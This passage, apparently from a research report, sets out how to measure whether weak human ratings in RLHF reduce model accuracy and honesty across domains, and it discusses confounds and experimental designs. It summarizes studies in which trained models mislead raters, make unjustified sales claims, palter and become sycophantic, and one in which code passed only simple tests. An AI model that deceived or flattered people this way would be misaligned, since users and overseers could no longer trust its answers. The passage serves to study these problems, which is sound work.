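After RLHF, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction score. Customers who could see only prices couldn't notice a false claim, so this is an extreme case of a weakly rated domain. The result is good evidence that such feedback can make a model much less honest, but it can't be used to calculate D for rater quality because there was no comparison group of customers who could check the facts.

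Liang and colleagues compared two kinds of unjustified claim. The share rose by 63.6 percentage points when the assistant had no information and by 56.1 points when its information contradicted the claim. The odds of making the claim grew about 21-fold and 16-fold, respectively. The 7.5-point difference is statistically significant but small compared with the rise in both groups.

To see whether the model had lost track of the facts, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability of the answer as its belief. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index:

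Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are nearly unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 during RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly kept its knowledge of the facts but become less committed to reporting them.

The index can also rise because a model needs less evidence to say yes, even if its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it says yes whenever its belief is above 0.5. The correlation is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48. An evaluator should therefore plot how often the model makes a claim at each level of belief, and compare those curves between domains before and after training.

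Some misleading replies contain no false statement, so an accuracy test would miss them. One example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk, a tactic called paltering. A language model labeled replies for paltering, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric. In the simulated shop, these became between 27 and 58 points more common after RLHF. The increase apparently extended beyond shopping but was much smaller there, at 8 to 10 points in a broader set of scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant and 4 to 10 points in a set of political questions.

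Comparing these increases between domains requires caution because people often disagreed about which replies the labels fit. The language model matched the majority's judgment 70% to 90% of the time, and its errors may be more common in some domains than in others. Before using such labels to calculate D, an evaluator should have people check a sample of replies from each domain, including replies from before and after training.

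## Other causes that produce the same pattern

A positive D can have causes other than poor rating. Ceilings, uniform sharpening and the prompt format can each produce one, and earlier sections describe how to deal with them. Most of the remaining causes arise because subjects that are hard to rate often also have less training data, rarer facts and less reliable answer keys. Some of these differences make D too large, while others can hide real damage caused by raters.

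### Unequal training

Developers train models more on some subjects than on others. Tülu 3's SFT data, for example, is heavy in mathematics. If a model improves more in mathematics than in history because it was trained on more mathematics, D is positive even with perfect raters. Developers may also add legal examples because they know a model is weak in law, and the gain from those examples can conceal harm from poor legal ratings.

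The number of examples per domain is only a rough measure of this difference, because some subjects benefit from training on others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science gained the most from reinforcement learning on other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the training included them. The paper suggests that base models had already seen far more mathematics, code and science in pretraining. Two domains with equal amounts of post-training data may therefore improve by different amounts.

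If unequal training is the cause, domains with more relevant data should improve more, regardless of who rated it, and differences should appear during SFT and RLVR as well as preference training. If poor rating is the cause, domains with less accurate raters should do worse than others with similar amounts of data, and the gap should appear during preference training. An evaluator with access to the data can add the logarithm of the number of examples per domain to the regression, interacted with post. The evaluator should count judged preference pairs separately, because pairs that nobody judged can't contain rating errors. Comparing two models whose developers used the same judge but a different mix of subjects also helps. If D follows the mix, the amount of data is the more likely cause.

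### Spillover between domains

Habits that raters reward in one subject can spread to others, and D does not measure harm that both groups of domains share. Suppose poor ratings add 10 points of error in the weakly rated domains, and a share s of that effect spreads to the strongly rated ones. D is then 10 × (1 − s), which is 5 points if half the effect spreads and zero if all of it does.

Sycophancy trained in one subject may spread almost completely to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five assistant models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The models then gave sycophantic advice about other subjects, such as finance, security and sports, about as often as in the subject used for training. A difference-in-differences between legal and financial advice would therefore have been close to zero, even though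 the training had made the models much more sycophantic.

Unsafe advice spread less evenly. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe advice about extreme sports and compared the rates of unsafe answers about sports and medicine on a transformed scale. The slope relating the two rates was 0.16 for Olmo 3 7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. When the researchers predicted one model's rates in new subjects from the other models' results, the predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved the rates in both subjects together.

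These experiments used SFT on deliberately bad answers, so they may overstate how far a slight tendency in preference data would spread. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar spread with the same kind of training. Models that learned sycophancy or confident fabrication in one domain showed the same behavior in others, including health, career advice and car maintenance.

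Spillover between domains can also make D too large. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often lowered coding performance. If training on a strongly rated subject similarly lowers performance in a weakly rated one, D will be positive even without any rating error.

An evaluator can look for spillover by reporting the change in each group as well as D. If harmful habits spread, sycophancy or error should rise during preference training even in domains where raters are good. But a rise in both groups could also come from a general change in style, such as a warmer tone, so it doesn't prove that the habit began in the weakly rated domains. When spillover is a concern, factual accuracy is a safer outcome to measure than sycophancy, because specific false facts probably spread less than habits do.

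### Thin pretraining coverage and hard questions

Some errors exist before any rater is involved. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

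Thin coverage can raise D even though D subtracts the base model's errors, because it also limits how much post-training can improve the model. For example, if raters are equally good in two domains and the right answer's reward is higher by two betas in both, post-training multiplies the right answer's odds by 7.4 in both. A right answer that starts at a probability of 40% rises to 83%, while one that starts at 2% rises only to 13%. D is then +32 points, but it is zero in log-odds because the odds grew by the same factor in both domains.

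Switching to log-odds removes only part of the problem. When a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, 48% of its answer pairs contain exactly one right answer. When it is right 2% of the time, only 4% do, so even excellent raters spend nearly all their time choosing between two wrong answers. SFT may also affect thinly covered subjects differently. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced fabricated answers and later increased them.

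Difficulty can also produce this pattern, since a long chain of reasoning is hard for both the model and its raters. If difficulty or sparse pretraining coverage is the cause, accuracy on hard questions and rare facts should improve less in every domain, including those with good raters. To check this, the evaluator can compare questions from different domains that the base model answers correctly equally often, as estimated from many samples. With open pretraining data such as Olmo 3's, they can also match questions by how often the relevant fact appears in the data.

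A stronger check uses subjects in which thin coverage and difficult rating do not occur together. Questions about a long story included in the prompt need little outside knowledge, but raters with only five minutes to read the story will often miss errors. Questions about obscure facts have thin coverage, but raters with a reliable reference page can easily judge the answers. If preference training adds error on the story questions but not on the obscure facts, poor rating is the better explanation.

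### Refusals and hedging

Safety training may make a model refuse more often in subjects such as medicine and law. If the scorer counts every refusal as an error, measured accuracy falls in those subjects even when the model has lost no knowledge.

Suppose a base model answers every question and gets 70% right in both medicine and mathematics. After post-training, it refuses a random 10% of the medical questions and 1% of the mathematics questions, and its other answers stay the same. Accuracy falls by 7 points in medicine and 0.7 in mathematics, so D is +6.3. The rate of wrong answers also falls, by 3 points in medicine and 0.3 in mathematics, so D for wrong answers is −2.7. Training on ratings from people who prefer wrong answers should instead make wrong answers more common.

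Hedging is harder to count because a reply such as "probably A, though B is possible" may contain the right answer, and graders may accept it more readily in some subjects than in others. The evaluator can rerun the test and require a single final answer. If D disappears, refusals or hedging probably caused it.

Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" can also produce uneven hedging. If developers optimize for such tests, the model may stop admitting uncertainty, mainly in the subjects the tests cover most.

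Refusals can also come from ratings, since raters may prefer caution in medical answers. So these checks separate a preference for caution from a preference for wrong answers, but they don't show whether raters or the developer's safety rules caused the caution.

### Ratings inherited through SFT data

Yang and colleagues found sycophancy at the end of SFT, but some of it may still come from ratings, because preference-trained models wrote many of the SFT answers. If so, using the SFT checkpoint as the baseline would leave out part of the effect of poor rating.

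Yang and colleagues say they can't identify this influence because the developers of the models that wrote the data haven't published detailed training recipes. As a preliminary check, they measured how strongly the Stanford Human Preferences data activated the direction they associate with sycophancy, and it scored lower than the SFT and preference data for all three model families. This is weak evidence that human preferences are not especially sycophantic, but it is of little use for judging the particular ratings that shaped the models that wrote the SFT data.

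If a model inherited errors in this way, it should repeat the specific mistakes of the model that wrote its SFT answers (the teacher). The evaluator can give the teacher the same questions and count how often the new errors match its wrong answers. This count needs a baseline because unrelated models also share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. A 65% match with the teacher would therefore be weak evidence of inheritance unless other models of similar accuracy matched much less often.

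Even a very close match wouldn't show where the teacher got the error, which could have come from its pretraining data. Finding the source would require the teacher's base model and checkpoints from each training stage, which developers of closed models rarely release.

### How answer-key errors change D

Subjects that are hard to rate are often hard to grade as well, because the person who writes the answer key faces the same difficulties as the raters. Suppose each question has two options and the key is wrong for a random share e of the questions. The model gets credit for a right answer with probability 1 − e and for a wrong answer with probability e:

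measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × (1 − true accuracy) = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

The first e is the same before and after post-training, so it cancels. Any change in accuracy shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e.

| Share of wrong keys (e) | Factor | A true 10-point loss reads as |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 10 points |
| 5% | 0.9 | 9 points |
| 10% | 0.8 | 8 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 6 points |
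| 50% | 0 | 0 points |

With four options, a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong key by chance. If a fraction e of the keys are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the options, the measured loss is the true loss multiplied by 1 − 4e/3. A 10-point loss is then measured as 8.7 points at e = 0.1 and 7.3 points at e = 0.2.

Random key errors can make D larger or smaller. Suppose post-training raises true accuracy by 10 points in both groups of domains, and 2% of the two-option keys are wrong in the strongly rated group and 20% in the weakly rated one. The measured gains are 9.6 and 6 points, so D is +3.6 although raters had no effect. If, with the same key error rates, post-training instead raises accuracy by 10 points in the strongly rated group and lowers it by 10 in the weakly rated one, the true D is 20 points but the measured D is 15.6.

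An evaluator who knows e can divide the measured change in each group by its factor. For graders that make different errors on right and wrong answers, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general factor as sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a sample of answers with known labels and then solves for the true accuracy:

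true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If measured accuracy is 68%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 70%, the estimate is 0.38 ÷ 0.60, or 63%.

Using one correction for two models is safe only if the grader judges both equally well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two other language models graded the answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

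| Subject and judge | Factor for Gemma | Factor for Qwen | True lead | Lead from raw verdicts | Lead after one shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

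Both judges were worse at grading biology, especially Gemma's answers. They ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the shared correction made the error larger. A method that used separate labeled answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but put its lead at 13 to 15 points. Base and post-trained models can differ greatly in style, so anyone using a model as the grader needs labeled answers from both models in every domain. Even those labels may not be enough if the grader is as poor as these judges were in biology.

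### Published rates of benchmark errors

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error, but the rate varies widely between subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key. When the researchers removed the flawed virology questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%, and its rank rose from 16th to joint first.

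Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked parts of 15 older tests. They report error rates of 5% for GSM8K and up to 30% for reading comprehension, although their counts show that they removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K problems they sampled. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets for translating English into formal logic and found errors in about 42% of the items in each. Correcting the errors changed models' scores by up to 23 points.

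*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Its reviewers accepted 668 as written, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revised questions had a flawed explanation but a correct answer, so the rate of wrong answer keys is lower than these figures suggest.

| Test | Share of items with errors | Source |
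|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 6.5% | Gema and colleagues |
| MMLU, virology | 57% | Gema and colleagues |
| MMLU, college chemistry | 25% | Gema and colleagues |
| MMLU, professional law | 18% | Gema and colleagues |
| MMLU, high school chemistry | 1% | Gema and colleagues |
| MMLU, high school geography | 0% | Gema and colleagues |
| GSM8K, sample | 5% to 9% | Vendrow and colleagues |
| FOLIO, validation set | 42.5% | *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* |
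| Humanity's Last Exam | 46% revised, 28% unsettled | Zhai and colleagues |

These rates include unclear questions and questions with several right answers, so they don't estimate e directly. They also don't follow difficulty closely. The sampled medical genetics questions in MMLU had no errors, while the two logic datasets had many, even though logic has definite answers. The evaluator therefore has to measure the error rate in each domain instead of assuming that it rises with difficulty.

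Answer-key errors also affect calibration. A model can look badly overconfident because it is confident in a right answer that the key marks as wrong. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points.

In some subjects, the problem is that no one agrees on the answer. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept as written, 37% of the mathematics answers were definitely wrong. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers couldn't verify about two thirds to three quarters of the answers. The researchers attempted repairs only in subjects where experts could settle disputes objectively, such as mathematics and chemistry. Corrected keys are therefore least likely to exist for the subjects where raters probably struggle most.

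### Errors that raters and the key share

The factor 1 − 2e applies only if errors in the answer key are unrelated to what raters prefer. If the key contains a misconception that the raters share, training toward the wrong answer raises the score.

Suppose a domain has 100 two-option questions, and the raters and the answer key share a misconception on 20 of them. Preference training moves the model toward the misconception on those 20 and leaves its other answers unchanged.

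| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right, 80 questions with a correct key | 60 | 60 |
| Truly right, 20 questions with the misconception | 12 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 72% | 62% |
| Measured accuracy | 68% | 78% |

The key is always wrong on the 20 questions, so e is 1, the factor is −1, and a true 10-point loss is measured as a 10-point gain. If training also made the model get 10 more of the other 80 questions wrong, the measured change would be zero, although true accuracy would have fallen by 20 points. An evaluator who knew only that 20% of the keys were wrong would use a factor of 0.6 and still find no change.

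Language models often seem to share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

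A model used as a grader can repeat the errors of a model used as a rater. Kim and colleagues found that model judges gave too little credit to more accurate models and too much to less accurate ones, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. GPT-4o judged the preference pairs for Tülu 3, so grading Tülu 3 with GPT-4o or a closely related model would be especially risky.

Adding a second automated judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another kind of judge, tended to make the same errors. Its data could not show whether the cause was overly literal reading, similar training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

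### Checking the answer key

To correct the change in accuracy for errors in the answer key, the evaluator needs to check only the questions on which the two models gave different answers. A question on which they gave the same answer adds nothing to the change, whether or not the key is right. If the models differ on 90 of 500 questions, experts need to check only those 90, including any that the key marked wrong for both models, because one of the two answers may be right.

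Checking only failures creates a bias. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the test or the grader. For example, one grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) where the key had the equivalent √6P/18. After the review, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

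For four of the six tests, though, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions that the model had passed stayed in, so the corrected scores on those tests are probably somewhat too high. An evaluator who checked only the post-trained model's failures would make post-training look better than it was, especially in domains where the answer keys have more errors.

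The experts should work out each answer without seeing the key, the ratings or the models' answers. Software can help them decide where to look first but can't replace them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had found flawed. The signs picked out between two and four of the nine. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. As they note, this misses errors shared by all the models, and those errors are the most likely to hide the effect of poor rating.

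Experts can hold the same misconception as the raters, especially if they learned from the same textbooks. Some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, using a new measurement, a formal proof or the outcome of an event that happened after the ratings. If D is positive on questions with such answers but close to zero on ordinary questions from the same domains, the raters and the ordinary answer key may share errors.

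### Too few domains

The evaluator can add each of these causes to the regression as a control, but ten domains are too few to separate the effects of many controls. A regression with a constant, rater error and five controls has seven coefficients, which leaves three degrees of freedom.

The larger difficulty is that the traits occur together. If rater error correlates at r with a control that explains nothing else, adding the control multiplies the standard error of rater error's estimated effect by 1/√(1 − r²). In the earlier ten-domain example, the standard error of D would rise from 4.0 points to 6.7 with a correlation of 0.8, and to 9.2 with a correlation of 0.9. Leaving out the control would keep the estimate precise, but the estimate would combine the effects of both causes.

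Adding domains helps only if some of them don't combine poor raters, an unreliable answer key and scarce training data. MMLU's 57 subjects are a useful starting point because each has a published error rate, though the evaluator would still have to measure how well raters judge each subject. A few subjects chosen to separate these causes, such as one with poor raters but a reliable answer key and plentiful training data, can be more informative than many that have all three problems.

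### Which checks separate the causes

The table lists the main prediction and the most useful check for each cause.

| Cause | Effect on D | What else it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal training | Either direction | Gains follow the amount of data, including during SFT and RLVR | Control for examples per domain; compare models with the same judge and different data |
| Spillover of bad habits | Too small | Harm also appears where raters are good | Report both changes; use specific facts as the outcome |
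| Thin coverage or hard questions | Usually too large | Rare and hard questions improve less in every domain | Match on base probability and frequency; include well-covered subjects with poor raters |
| Refusals and hedging | Either direction | Accuracy and wrong answers can fall together | Report refusals separately; require a final answer |
| Ratings inherited through SFT | Too small if measured from the SFT checkpoint | The model repeats its teacher's mistakes | Compare errors with the teacher's and with those of unrelated models |
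| Random key errors | Either direction | Gains and losses both shrink | Have experts check questions with different answers |
| Key errors shared with raters | Too small, zero or reversed | Scores rise as true accuracy falls | Use answers that don't depend on opinion |
| Traits that occur together | Unclear cause | Estimates change greatly when controls change | Add domains that break the pattern |

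If spillover is complete, D is zero whether raters did great harm or none, so no observational check can remove this problem. Inherited ratings also remain a problem when the teacher model's training is secret, as do errors shared by raters and the answer key in subjects with no independent way to establish the answer. If poor rating always occurs with another trait in the available domains, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

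## Testing the explanation by changing the feedback

Domains with poor ratings often also have thin training data or an unreliable answer key, but researchers can isolate the effect of the ratings by changing only the ratings. They train two copies of a model on the same questions and answers from one domain, one with careful ratings and the other with hurried ones. The domain's difficulty, training coverage and answer key are the same for both copies, so none of these can explain a difference in error.

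Suppose a model gets 40% of medical questions wrong after SFT, and preference training lowers this to 30% with careful ratings but only to 35% with hurried ratings of the same answers. The hurried ratings then account for the 5-point difference. This comparison doesn't require a strongly rated domain or an assumption of parallel trends. Errors in the answer key could still shrink or hide the difference, but random errors couldn't create it.

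*RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find doubtful human labels in two preference datasets and reversed them, changing 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. DPO on the changed labels improved the model's win rate over the SFT model more than DPO on the original labels did. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's, so this result doesn't show that factual errors fell. *RLHS* (2025) instead changed when evaluators gave feedback. They rated a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulated outcome of following it, and the paper compared these ratings with ratings given straight after the conversation.

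### Flawed and correct rewards in reading and programming

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with flawed rewards and then with a correct one. They used questions from QuALITY, cut down to two options each, and programming problems from APPS, which average about 34 tests each. On QuALITY, the model had to choose an answer and argue for it.

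The researchers tried two flawed rewards for reading. One was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

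People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 reading evaluators had the story and three minutes per question, and the 10 programming evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Flawed reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
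|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, so the models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF, since they still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs.

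With the task-specific reward, the raters' accuracy went from somewhat better than chance to somewhat worse. Rater accuracy can therefore change within a domain, and measuring it on answers from an SFT model may overestimate how well the same raters will judge answers from later in training.

Wen and colleagues report the closest comparison to a test of the rating hypothesis in an appendix. They repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness rose. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. The starting models and tasks were the same, so this is good evidence that the reward made the difference.

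In the reading task, though, the correct reward was more accurate than the flawed ones and also did not depend on the argument. Training therefore did not reward more persuasive writing, which could explain part of the smaller rise in false positives. The programming comparison is cleaner because the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass.

### Problems in the reading experiment

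Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs may account for much of the result. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

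The language model also received little of the story, because the code cut its input to fewer than 500 tokens and the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. For the programming tasks, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read.

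They then fixed the reading experiment with the general reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose along with the reward during RLHF, going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%.

In a further run, they kept the newer model and the written reasoning but removed the story text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but it doesn't fully explain the original decline, even though in their summary they attribute the problem entirely to the missing information. The older model or the lack of written reasoning must have contributed, unless the small decline was noise.

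In the December 2025 version of the critique, the original researchers reply that they left out the story deliberately to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also point out that popular training software often shortens inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice. The human evaluators in the same study had the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

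Several results still stand after the critique. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the false-positive rates still describe the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They also did not retrain the programming model, whose inputs were cut less severely. The run with the correct reward is further evidence that shortened inputs don't explain everything. If the code shortened the stories in that run too, accuracy improved despite the cuts.

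Together, the two studies suggest that training with a reward that can't detect wrong answers can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. The repaired experiment suggests that an ordinary reward model can improve accuracy when it has the information it needs. But a judge that never sees the story is an extreme case of poor rating, and neither study shows how much error typical hurried raters would add.

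### More sycophancy without misjudged answers

Blank and colleagues changed the preference data for Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B while starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU and how often it gave up a right answer after an objection that named no alternative.

| SFT model | Preference data for DPO | Right answers given up | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
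| Olmo 3 | None | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| Olmo 3 | Developers' full dataset | 31.6% | 57.5% |
| Olmo 3 | Judged pairs only | 21.1% | 57.2% |
| Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 32B preferred over 0.6B | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 0.6B preferred over 32B | 0.6% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 | None | 11.4% | 57.6% |
| Tülu 3 | Developers' dataset, judged by GPT-4o | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| Tülu 3 | Same prompts, Qwen 3 32B preferred over 0.6B | 27.0% | 58.5% |
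| Tülu 3 | Olmo 3's dataset | 28.6% | 57.3% |

Tülu 3 became less sycophantic when trained on its own preference data and more than twice as sycophantic when trained on Olmo 3's. No rater judged the pairs in which the larger Qwen model's answer was always marked as preferred, and the answers looked neutral. In the full Olmo 3 dataset, a language model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones.

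Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, DPO moves the trained model toward the first writer and away from the second, even in behavior that doesn't appear in the data. The larger Qwen model gave up 13.6% of its right answers when challenged, compared with 0.6% for the smaller one. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models.

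Sycophancy could rise during preference training even if the raters judge accurately, so a rise alone doesn't show that they are at fault. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic in these tests, and they also tend to write better answers. Raters who correctly pick the better answer will pick the larger models' answers more often, which may also teach the model being trained to be sycophantic.

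The experiment doesn't rule out the raters as a cause either, because Blank and colleagues changed the writers and the direction of the preference but not a judge's accuracy. The judged pairs raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 by 8.6 points, and some of that increase could come from the judge's mistakes. The results from the reversed pairs are also hard to interpret because those pairs damaged the model in other ways. Its MMLU accuracy fell by 17 points, partly because about a fifth of its replies contained no answer letter.

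A test of rating quality should therefore use the same answers in both conditions and change only the labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives another reason for this. In its controlled comparisons, the quality of the preferred answer affected the results far more than the quality gap between the two answers. If careful and hurried raters judged different sets of answers, a difference in answer quality could easily look like an effect of rating quality.

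### Training for warmth as a placebo test

A placebo test applies a method to a case where the supposed cause is absent. If the method still finds an effect, something else can produce that effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides a useful placebo test for the comparison between domains, although it was not designed as one.

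In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five post-trained assistants, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to write in a warmer style. The training data was 3,667 replies from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more caring. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every factual detail unchanged, and the paper reproduces the instructions in full. This was supervised fine-tuning on a single set of examples, so there were no raters who could judge some subjects more accurately than others.

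| Test | Increase in error after warmth training |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical questions) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 points |

With medicine as the weakly rated domain and trivia as the strongly rated one, D is +3.7 points. An evaluator who compared only the models before and after training might conclude that raters had judged the medical answers poorly, even though there were no ratings.

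The 3.7 points are less certain than the overall harm. Each of these two tests had 500 questions. With a fifth of the answers changing between right and wrong, the standard error of D would be about 1.3 points if the five models changed their answers independently, and about 2.8 if they all changed on the same questions. The size of the gap also depends on whether the increase in error is measured in points or as a proportion of the starting error, since tests with low starting error had the largest relative increases.

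Standard tests provide a clearer contrast. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU stayed about the same, except that the smallest model fell 8.6 points on MMLU. With medicine as the weakly rated domain and school mathematics as the strongly rated one, D would be close to +9 points. Some of this may come from the test format, because the models answered the medical questions in open conversation, while the GSM8K prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

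To test whether the harm came from warmth or from fine-tuning in general, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

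The placebo is imperfect because the assistants had already been through preference training. The researchers suggest that raters may have taught them to put warmth before correctness, so warmth training could have strengthened an effect that ratings had already produced. Repeating the experiment on an SFT checkpoint with no preference training would rule out direct effects of the model's own raters, but not effects of ratings inherited through the SFT data.

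### Assigning ratings to domains at random

None of these studies varied the quality of the ratings across many domains. Researchers could do so with an open recipe such as Tülu 3 8B or Olmo 3 7B.

Researchers would first choose about 40 domains and pair those with similar accuracy at the SFT checkpoint. As in the observational comparison, they should use half of the test questions to match the domains and the other half to measure the outcome.

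The SFT model would then write two answers to each training question. Because one model writes both, the label can't reveal which model wrote an answer, which was the problem Blank and colleagues found. The researchers would keep the pairs with exactly one right answer and collect two ratings of each. A specialist with reference works and plenty of time would give the careful rating, and a non-specialist with a minute and no search engine would give the hurried one.

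A coin toss would decide which domain in each matched pair gets careful ratings and which gets hurried ones. A second training run would reverse every assignment, so each domain could be compared with itself across the two runs. Anything that raises or lowers error equally across a whole run would cancel out, because each run has equal numbers of domains with careful and hurried ratings. Within each run, random assignment would also break the usual link between poor ratings and other traits of a domain, such as reliance on rare facts.

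Before training, the researchers need to check that the two conditions really differ. If careful raters choose the right answer 90% of the time and hurried ones 85%, finding no effect would be only weak evidence about poor rating. They should also record who gave each rating, when, and under what conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that existing datasets don't reliably identify raters and usually lack direct information about their state, so researchers can rarely reconstruct these conditions later.

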